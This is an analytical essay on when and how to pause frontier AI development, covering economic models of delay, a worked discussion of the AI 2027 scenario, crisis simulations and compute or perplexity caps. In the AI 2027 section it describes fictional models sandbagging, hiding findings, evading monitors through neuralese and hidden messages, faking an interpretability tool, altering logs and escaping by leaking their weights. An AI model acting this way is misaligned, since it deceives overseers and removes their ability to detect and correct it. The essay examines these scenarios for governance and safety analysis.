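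A pause can end on a set date unless officials renew it, as under the FRONTIER Act, or last until they lift it, as under the AI Kill Switch Act. Suppose a year's pause costs 2 units, spread evenly over four quarters, and most of the benefit comes early, with the d of 0.1 divided into 0.05 for the first quarter, 0.03 for the second, 0.015 for the third and 0.005 for the fourth. At a suspicion of 5%, each of the first three quarters is worth more than its cost of 0.5, but the fourth is not. If a good test finds no danger after the first quarter, the second is no longer worth its cost. An order that expires every three months unless renewed makes officials check whether the next quarter is still worth its cost.

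A company that expects to restart in 90 days has little reason to begin research that takes a year, and may wait instead. The most important evidence can also be slow to arrive, as the Hugging Face inquiry showed. Officials can partly fix these problems with short pauses by announcing at the start what evidence they will want at each renewal.

An open-ended pause gives researchers more time, but it may never end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it, because people who dread an imminent risk may say "not today" each time they consider ending the pause. Having to renew a pause doesn't prevent this, but it at least forces somebody to give a reason for continuing. If new tests could confirm or dispel the suspicion, a short renewable pause seems better. A longer one makes sense when officials can name the research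 they are waiting for and say how long it will probably take.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue more formally for limits that change with the evidence. In their model, people learn about a technology both by developing it and by letting time pass, and nobody can reverse its development. The company developing the technology may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm to others or too much about its own gains. The regulator caps how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives.

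Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right cap of this kind gives society the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately learns. If the company goes slower than the cap, it does so for reasons that also benefit society, such as keeping the option to stop if bad news arrives. Under their assumptions, this is also the only such policy that a regulator would never later have reason to abandon. A regulator that promised a two-year pause regardless of new evidence, for example, would want to break that promise if strong evidence of safety arrived in month three. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap, which is a large assumption for AI.

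### How long to delay superintelligence

The best-known economic models estimate how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of very advanced AI, which is a broader question than whether to pause one suspect system. Their estimates range from about 2% to more than 90%.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would fall to 33%.

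That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting removes about two percentage points of risk in the first year. But the people who die that year lose their 80% chance of a very long life, which averages to a loss of about two points across the whole population. The two almost cancel out, so the best delay is only eight months. The table shows how the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* varies.

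| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 50%, future discounted at 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when safety work is slow but not useless. If it is very fast, researchers soon finish, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting. Bostrom also considers a case in which safety work speeds up once the system is finished, because researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, using the results to decide whether to launch or wait works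 better than any date fixed in advance.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The expected yearly loss is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using AI. At a risk of 2% a year, the loss is 12%, and they should stop immediately.

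How long they should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A common assumption is that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, by which point the risk of extinction would have reached 4%.

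Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. If well-being has a ceiling, people should accept an extinction risk of only about 2–5% in exchange for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth would barely raise that figure. But if AI also halved the death rate, they should accept 25–30%, because rich people value longer lives far more than extra consumption.

Neither model includes the option of pausing to make AI safer, though Jones notes that people might want to. Houlden (2024) added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that chose the best length of pause, and in the corrected version some pause is worthwhile in certain cases. The error is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single output of these models.

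### Why the models disagree

The biggest disagreement is over whose lives count. Bostrom counts only existing people, most of whom would die before they could benefit if the delay lasted several decades. If future generations count too, they would lose everything to extinction but very little to a delay. Bostrom's own 2003 work showed that very long delays could then be justified. A critic on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that few readers would realise how much depends on excluding future people, although the subtitle does mention "Existing People".

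Giving weight to future generations doesn't always favour delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, such as engineered viruses, that superintelligence might help prevent. In Jones's model, caring more about the future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also makes everyone live longer, caring more about the future makes people accept risks above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

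Discounting, which means giving future benefits less weight, matters most when safety research is slow. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice in the table changes from "launch at once" to "never launch" when the discount rate rises from zero to 3%. This is because discounting reduces the value of centuries of extra life but not the weight given to the chance of dying this year. Bostrom adds that discounting can instead favor launching sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better, because people would be impatient to start enjoying it.

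The models also differ in when the danger arises. In Bostrom's, the catastrophe happens at launch, so the best time to pause is just before launch. In Gan's, danger builds up throughout development, and it is normally best to pause early. If stronger systems make safety research three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start the pause in Gan's model moves to about month nine of 18. The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before some of the AI systems had been released, which fits Gan's model better.

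Bostrom's paper gives less reason to oppose a short pause than it first appears to. Suppose a three-month pause delays the medical benefits of superintelligence by three months. At his assumed death rate of 2.5% a year, about 0.6% of people would die in that time, so C is about 0.6% of L. With d at 0.1, the threshold is about 6%, and an alarm that raised the suspicion to 30% would easily justify the pause. But the 2.5% rate is a simplification that exaggerates near-term deaths. Bostrom also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.2% of the world's population in three months, which puts the threshold back at about 2%.

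The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, rejects Bostrom's conclusion even for people his age. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom himself says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to the arithmetic

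Some people object that a large enough L can justify anything. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-billion suspicion seems enough to justify a pause. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that this is a problem and argue that democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would impose extreme burdens on people alive today. They add that governments don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

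In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios, even if he gives no weight to future generations. His January 2025 draft compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

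If each life is valued at $10 million, the example's ratio of 500 to 1 would mean that the pause costs $20,000 for every person at risk. The ratio can therefore be that high without counting future people. However, the $10 million figure comes from how people value small risks, and it is less reliable for a disaster that kills everyone.

When L is very large, C hardly matters and the decision depends on whether d is positive. If a pause would move the work to a more reckless company, or leave a dangerous model running while nobody learned anything, a larger L would strengthen the case against pausing.

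Another common objection is that the probabilities are made up. Jones describes his own risk figures as "completely made up". Gan cites estimates ranging from medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75%, though they don't all measure the same thing. The economist Danial Lashkari reasonably praised Jones's 2025 paper for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data, but that doesn't make the figures more reliable.

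In practice, officials don't need an exact number. If d is 0.1 and their experts' estimates of p run from 5% to 30%, all the estimates are above the threshold, so officials don't need to settle which is right. When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, officials can look for a choice that they would not badly regret. Suppose p is 5% but d might be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.2. Pausing would lose 1.75 units at worst, while continuing could forgo a gain of 8, so pausing is the safer choice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this approach to choose a rule that minimizes the worst regret before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The weakness of this approach is that one extreme and implausible case can decide the result.

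Gan asks instead what a regulator could guarantee. In that scenario, no rule can both cap the monthly risk at about 1.6% per company and limit the delay to a year if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Spending a year entirely on safety research, then developing at the usual pace, achieves both if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. A regulator would then need evidence only that productivity was above some minimum. Nobody has that evidence yet, but it is easier to look for than an exact value.

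Companies could also game a fixed trigger. If a company knows which test can stop its work and what the pass mark is, its staff have a strong reason to train the model until it passes, whether or not they have removed the fault. That would turn the 80% test into the 20% one, and officials who still trusted a clean result would let through most of the misaligned models. Officials could also cheat by choosing a value of p that gave the decision they wanted.

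Leaving everything to officials' judgement would make the second problem worse, as the unexplained order against Anthropic showed. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports changing limits as evidence arrives, and their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about caps on research. But neither result requires the regulator to keep its reasoning secret. A regulator could publish its threshold and its estimates of p, d, L and C with each decision, while changing the tests often and keeping them from developers until the tests are run. It could also treat a real incident as a trigger whatever the test scores, because training a model for the tests can't erase the evidence that it attacked a stranger's computer.

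## A committee vote worked through: the AI 2027 scenario

A committee of executives and officials may well have to decide whether a threshold for pausing has been met, while a rival is close behind and most members can't assess the evidence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts such a committee and follows its decision to two opposite endings. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what would happen, but it is useful as a thought experiment because it specifies who votes, what they know and what follows, and a reader can dispute each step.

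*AI 2027* describes itself as an attempt at accurate prediction and "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors set it in 2027 because that was roughly their most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

### Who votes, and on what

By September 2027 in the story, the American company OpenBrain has built Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain has not released it, but runs 300,000 copies internally, each at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity, while an older model, Agent-3, monitors its work. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind.

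Agent-3 then notices that Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when random noise is added to its workings. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been underperforming on purpose. Probes, detectors trained to recognise patterns of activity inside a model, also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. In separate experiments with deliberately misaligned models, OpenBrain's methods fail to detect or remove the misalignment. This evidence doesn't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, because the probes often raise false alarms and the experiments show only that a misaligned model could go unnoticed.

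A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House expands OpenBrain's existing defence contract to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. Ten people vote, splitting 6–4 in both endings, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how many seats each side has.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on this model, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive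 pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

That compromise is the most believable part of the meeting, and probably the most dangerous. It lets a hesitant member do something without giving anything up. But when the committee votes to continue, the fixes remove the warning signs without correcting the fault that caused them.

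| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to continue internal use | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| What happens to Agent-4 | Minor fixes, then it designs its successor | Restricted, investigated, then shut down |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People keep control, but very few of them hold it |

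The committee hears the same evidence in both endings. The slowdown wins because of public pressure and the members' own fears, and a switch by only two of the ten members would reverse either result. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and prevents it from appearing. It also builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but always reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. AI 2027 says December 2027, two months after the vote, is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

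### Locking the shared memory

The first restriction in the slowdown ending is milder than the worried researchers wanted. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but locks the memory that its copies share.

An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It has to write something down and read it back to reason for longer than a single pass through its network allows. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each carries about 17 bits of information, roughly as much as one of the numbers the model uses internally. But the model's internal state at each step contains thousands of those numbers. In the scenario, OpenBrain feeds that state back into the model, and this could pass on over 1,000 times as much information as a token does. AI 2027 calls the result "neuralese". Agent-4's long-term memories take the same form, and all the copies doing a job can share one memory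 bank.

People can't read long lists of numbers the way they read a model's written reasoning. They have to rely on probes or ask the model to translate, and a dishonest model can mistranslate. Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's neuralese either. One copy of Agent-4 could therefore put a plan in the shared memory, and thousands of others could act on it, without leaving a record that a monitor understands.

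After the lock, half a million copies of Agent-4 have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything. Each copy may still be misaligned, and its private reasoning is still in neuralese. But the copies can no longer coordinate easily, and many have to invent new lies to support the old ones. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector.

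The lock is less disruptive than a shutdown, is easy to reverse and produces new evidence. In those respects it resembles the short hold that can be worth ordering on a fairly weak suspicion. AI 2027 gives no figure for how much the lock alone slows research, though copies that exchange far less information would presumably work more slowly. The later change of model cuts the speed of research on better algorithms by about 70%, from 70 times what people could manage alone with Agent-4 to 20 times with its first replacement. Even at the lower speed, a month's work equals 20 months of unaided human research.

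When AI 2027 came out, its authors knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its frontier models. The models in the 2026 incidents wrote out their reasoning in words, though those words were sometimes misleading. A memory lock would also be harder to maintain than the story implies. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents, which were much weaker than Agent-4, soon found a new way to exchange messages after losing their first one. OpenBrain would have to close or watch every other channel too, including coded meanings in ordinary English. AI 2027 itself suggests that models trained to make their reasoning look good might learn to pass hidden messages that seem harmless to monitors.

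### From investigation to a rebuilt model

OpenBrain next brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Previously, about ten specialists had access to the project. The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The versions all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, an excuse simple enough for each to think of alone. When the researchers press for details, the answers contradict each other.

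Using the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 had largely discovered how to understand the inner workings of neural networks, and had hidden this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders shut it down, though AI 2027 remarks that most people would have needed far less evidence. In this story, the committee gets the evidence that justifies its vote only because it voted to restrict the model first, so a rule requiring proof before any restriction would have left Agent-4 running.

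Older models such as Agent-3 take over the work, and OpenBrain builds a replacement called Safer-1, which has no neuralese and has to reason in English. The developers avoid rewarding it for reasoning that looks good, since that could teach it to hide its intentions. They use software to reword its text, which disrupts hidden codes, and on large tasks they have separate copies make, explain and carry out the plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning well enough to catch any serious plotting. The developers study how its aims differ from the intended ones and use what they learn to improve their training methods. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

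In this recovery, OpenBrain uses Agent-4, the model suspected of sabotage, to help train its replacement, Safer-1, because research now moves too fast for people to keep up unaided. This is hard to accept, since it is close to what the worried researchers warned about. A real company with no trustworthy model capable of the work would have to choose between the risk of using a suspect one and a much longer delay.

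OpenBrain also loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown. To restore it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the frontier projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, and by February 2028 it is ahead again. The plan works because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue in return for places in the new organisation. If one of them had refused, the government might have faced a court fight lasting through the winter.

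### Whether the suspect model would cooperate

Agent-4 is surprisingly passive for a model that can outthink its developers. In an online discussion of the scenario, a reader asked why Agent-4 did not plant a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leak embarrassing facts about committee members who wanted to slow down. Staff on both sides would presumably also ask it for advice.

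One of the authors called this the best objection the team had received. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics, that trying to escape would be very risky for it, and that the committee could order the lock before Agent-4 learned of the decision. Players had tried none of these tactics in the team's own games. He also thought that if Agent-4 did manipulate the committee, the result would look like the race ending, so the objection mostly makes the slowdown ending less likely. That concession is fair, but the reader had a good answer about secrecy. Engineers would need to plan, write and test the lock on a network that Agent-4 protects. A real oversight body would need its controls built and tested before it suspected anything, and a way to communicate outside the company's systems.

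AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a variant in which Agent-4 does fight back. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. Agent-4 expects that its developers may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the theft. When OpenBrain locks the shared memory after the leak to the press, a copy of Agent-4 is already in China.

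The president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has altered its own logs and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. In November, Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it. The crisis ends with a treaty that at first requires switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and with a secret deal that leaves humanity a quarter of the resources in space.

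In the variant, a domestic stop comes too late because the model has already left the company's machines. Competition makes everyone hurry, but it also gives the government Elara-3 to fall back on, which is part of the reason it can give up Agent-4. In the original story, OpenBrain has to return to an older model and build a new one.

The authors admit that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions", and they think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most likely to them. They then looked for a path from the same vote that would leave people in control, which they found harder. The good outcome in the slowdown ending is therefore no evidence that slowing down would work. The authors prefer the vote to slow down, but they reject many of the later choices, and their own policy proposals, published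 in 2026, are quite different.

AI 2027 may be too pessimistic in at least one of its assumptions. It says that if models still reason mostly in honest English when they automate AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more hopeful.

### How much power the committee ends up with

When the rival companies join, the committee grows to five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the models' goals and rules, and its formal orders override those of individual project leaders. Some members fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world, for example by giving them secret instructions to obey one person. To make plotting harder, all members can read the logs of all conversations with the models except those of ordinary customers.

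The public knows little about any of this. During the 2028 election, the opposition candidate says Congress should control the AIs, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. The committee gives both parties equal access to AI campaign help, partly from idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this arrangement can't last and think the committee would eventually have to give up its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy. They find both outcomes plausible. They suggest training AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, giving many groups access to the same capabilities, and allowing the most powerful uses only while many people are watching.

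Much of this danger comes from letting the body that can stop a model also command it and write its successors' rules. Stopping a model doesn't require those other powers. The original ten-person committee was closer to a pure oversight body, but company leaders still voted on whether to stop their own most valuable product, with no court to review the result. The FRONTIER Act would give the company no vote.

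### Officials and experts in the same position

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and AIs involved. Steven Adler, in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, described playing the AI in the AI 2027 team's game. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals. Another participant compared two of the team's games. In one, an alarmed and unusually competent US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was alarmed and competent, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected, and the AIs won easily. The contrast fits the participant's view that China has much less leverage than the United States, but two games are very weak evidence, especially when the organisers decide in advance who will be competent.

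A longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, focuses more on the race between countries and companies than on a single decision to stop. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically lasts four to five hours and has four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI. One of its creators, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, said attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

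RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a two-hour format. Girven reported that his team there had run 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios in a year, totalling over 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. One scenario, "Robot Insurgency", deals with loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that the scenario's players prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The OpenBrain committee had no such plan for a suspect model, only an agreement to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

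In "Two Moonshots", another RAND scenario, players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Those who believed that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. On a real committee, the same belief could lead members to skip the checks that might reveal a misaligned model.

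Senior officials have taken part in such exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, run with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. The exercise in *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, was closer to the committee's problem. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure.

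Officials can learn from exercises like these that they don't know whom to call or what they are allowed to order. But the exercises can't show how a superhuman model would behave, because a person has to play it. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than his. The author replied that nobody had tried the reader's tactics in the team's games, but an actual Agent-4 might think of things that no player did. The players also know that a vote to stop won't lose any company billions and a vote to continue won't kill anyone.

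A single session can't show which argument changed people's minds. To test whether fear of a rival decides the vote, organisers would have to give many similar groups the same evidence about the model, tell some that the rival was two months behind and others that it was two years behind, and compare their votes.

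## Slowing development through limits on computing power and training

A committee can lock down a single model it distrusts, but to slow a whole company, or all of them, officials have to limit something that every developer needs and outsiders can measure. The usual choice is compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models.

### Why compute is easier to limit than ideas

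A government can ration computing power more easily than the data, ideas and skilled people that developers also need. Researchers take their ideas with them to the next job, and a dataset costs almost nothing to copy. Each chip can do only a limited amount of work in a day, so frontier training takes tens of thousands of them. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they draw as much electricity as a city. Very few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

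Officials can also count compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second when training a model. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in the same time. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, the compute used to train leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. That growth is the main reason to expect that limiting compute would also limit what models can do.

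### Caps on the size of a training run

The simplest rule forbids any training run above a fixed size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) explains that developers would also have to declare runs above 10²² FLOP and get approval for them. Ten H100 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in a month, so inspectors would need to know about nearly every small cluster in the world.

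Existing laws set their thresholds higher and use them only to decide who must follow safety rules. The EU presumes that a model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's transparency law covers models above 10²⁶. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected that ten models would exceed 10²⁶ by 2026, and over 200 by 2030.

In early December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they included models that had advanced the frontier. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which had looked like a sensible boundary for the frontier, would have stopped none of those models. If McCandlish counted training the way California's law does, most of this year's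 Claude models may not qualify as frontier models under it.

A lower threshold would cover more companies that are far from the frontier. David Sacks objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, saying it would raise costs for smaller developers and so favour the richest labs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. McCandlish's figures for Claude are less than a tenth of that. The two men may have been describing different models, but the gap shows how much anyone setting a threshold depends on what companies choose to disclose.

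Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap every year. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could use about 10²⁵ FLOP to match what takes 10²⁶ today. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would subject more universities and small firms to it.

A cap is also hard to apply when training resembles ordinary use. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, the same work that chips do when serving customers. More compute for reasoning can also improve a finished model's answers without further training. Toby Ord of Oxford University argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect on governance depends on how companies use the extra inference compute. If they use it mainly to serve customers, they have less need for power-hungry data centres, which are easier to find. If they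 use it inside the lab, it becomes part of a more complex training process.

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Companies prefer to keep the chips close together because they exchange results constantly, but Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Using many small sites would be slower and more expensive, though a company facing a ban might accept that.

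### Capping what pretraining achieves

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring a model's loss in pretraining, the text-prediction phase that comes before reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity expresses this loss as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if he uses natural logarithms.

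One proposal is for developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Such a limit would cover better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, because a lower perplexity counts regardless of how much compute a company used to reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted a METR employee who preferred perplexity to a compute measure for this reason.

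The companies' figures are not directly comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models each give the right word a probability of one in 16, a model that writes the word as one token has a perplexity of 16 on that word, while a model that writes it as two equally predictable tokens has a perplexity of 4. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), by AI Futures Project researchers, suggests that an outside body could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

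Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but listed three drawbacks, the first being that loss doesn't reflect progress in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported his figures from Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

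Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the crude example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

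The third drawback is the most worrying if misalignment is the reason for slowing down. Companies that can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

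Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would do more good than harm, since companies could add other limits later. But they find it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss alone would come too late.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August the AI Futures Project published four options for the US government, starting with the simplest. It said the government could already impose limits with little preparation. Readers disputed this because, as one commenter put it, no law lets anyone impose such limits.

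The simplest option is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Taken literally, this requirement would also stop internal use, including safety experiments. The AI Futures Project presents this option as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready. A company could evade the requirement by selling access to a friendly firm that did research on its behalf.

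Another option is to set minimum shares for how a company uses its compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors inside the company would check the split. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. This would give it a strong reason not to hide capability research there, since rivals could read it, so the auditors wouldn't have to decide which projects count as safety research. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares.

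A government could instead let companies divide their compute as they like but require them to use only older models for AI research. Under the suggested rule, a model must have finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

It considers a ceiling on risk the best option in principle. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would require the company to keep that danger below, say, a 1% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster each month. A company could then keep advancing where it had a strong safety case, and would have a reason to adopt a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient.

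A limit of 1% a month is less strict than it sounds. One company at the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, and four such companies would together run a risk of about 38% if their risks were independent. The limit is also hard to enforce, because experts' estimates of such risks differ so widely that a company could probably find a respectable assessor to say it was below the limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that this option is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government because it relies on subjective judgement.

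### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and would normally use 50 for capability research (training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with both). Under the suggested minimums, 70 units go to customers and 25 to published safety work. That leaves 5 units for capability research, a tenth of the usual amount.

A tenfold cut in computing power may slow progress by less than a factor of ten, because researchers would drop the least promising experiments first and can test many ideas on small models before trying them on large ones. One way to represent this is to assume that the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to some power *a*. A tenfold cut would then make progress ten times slower if *a* is 1, about 3.2 times slower if *a* is 0.5, and about two times slower if *a* is 0.3. The right value for a frontier lab is uncertain, and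 it may change as AI agents do more of the thinking, since they use compute too.

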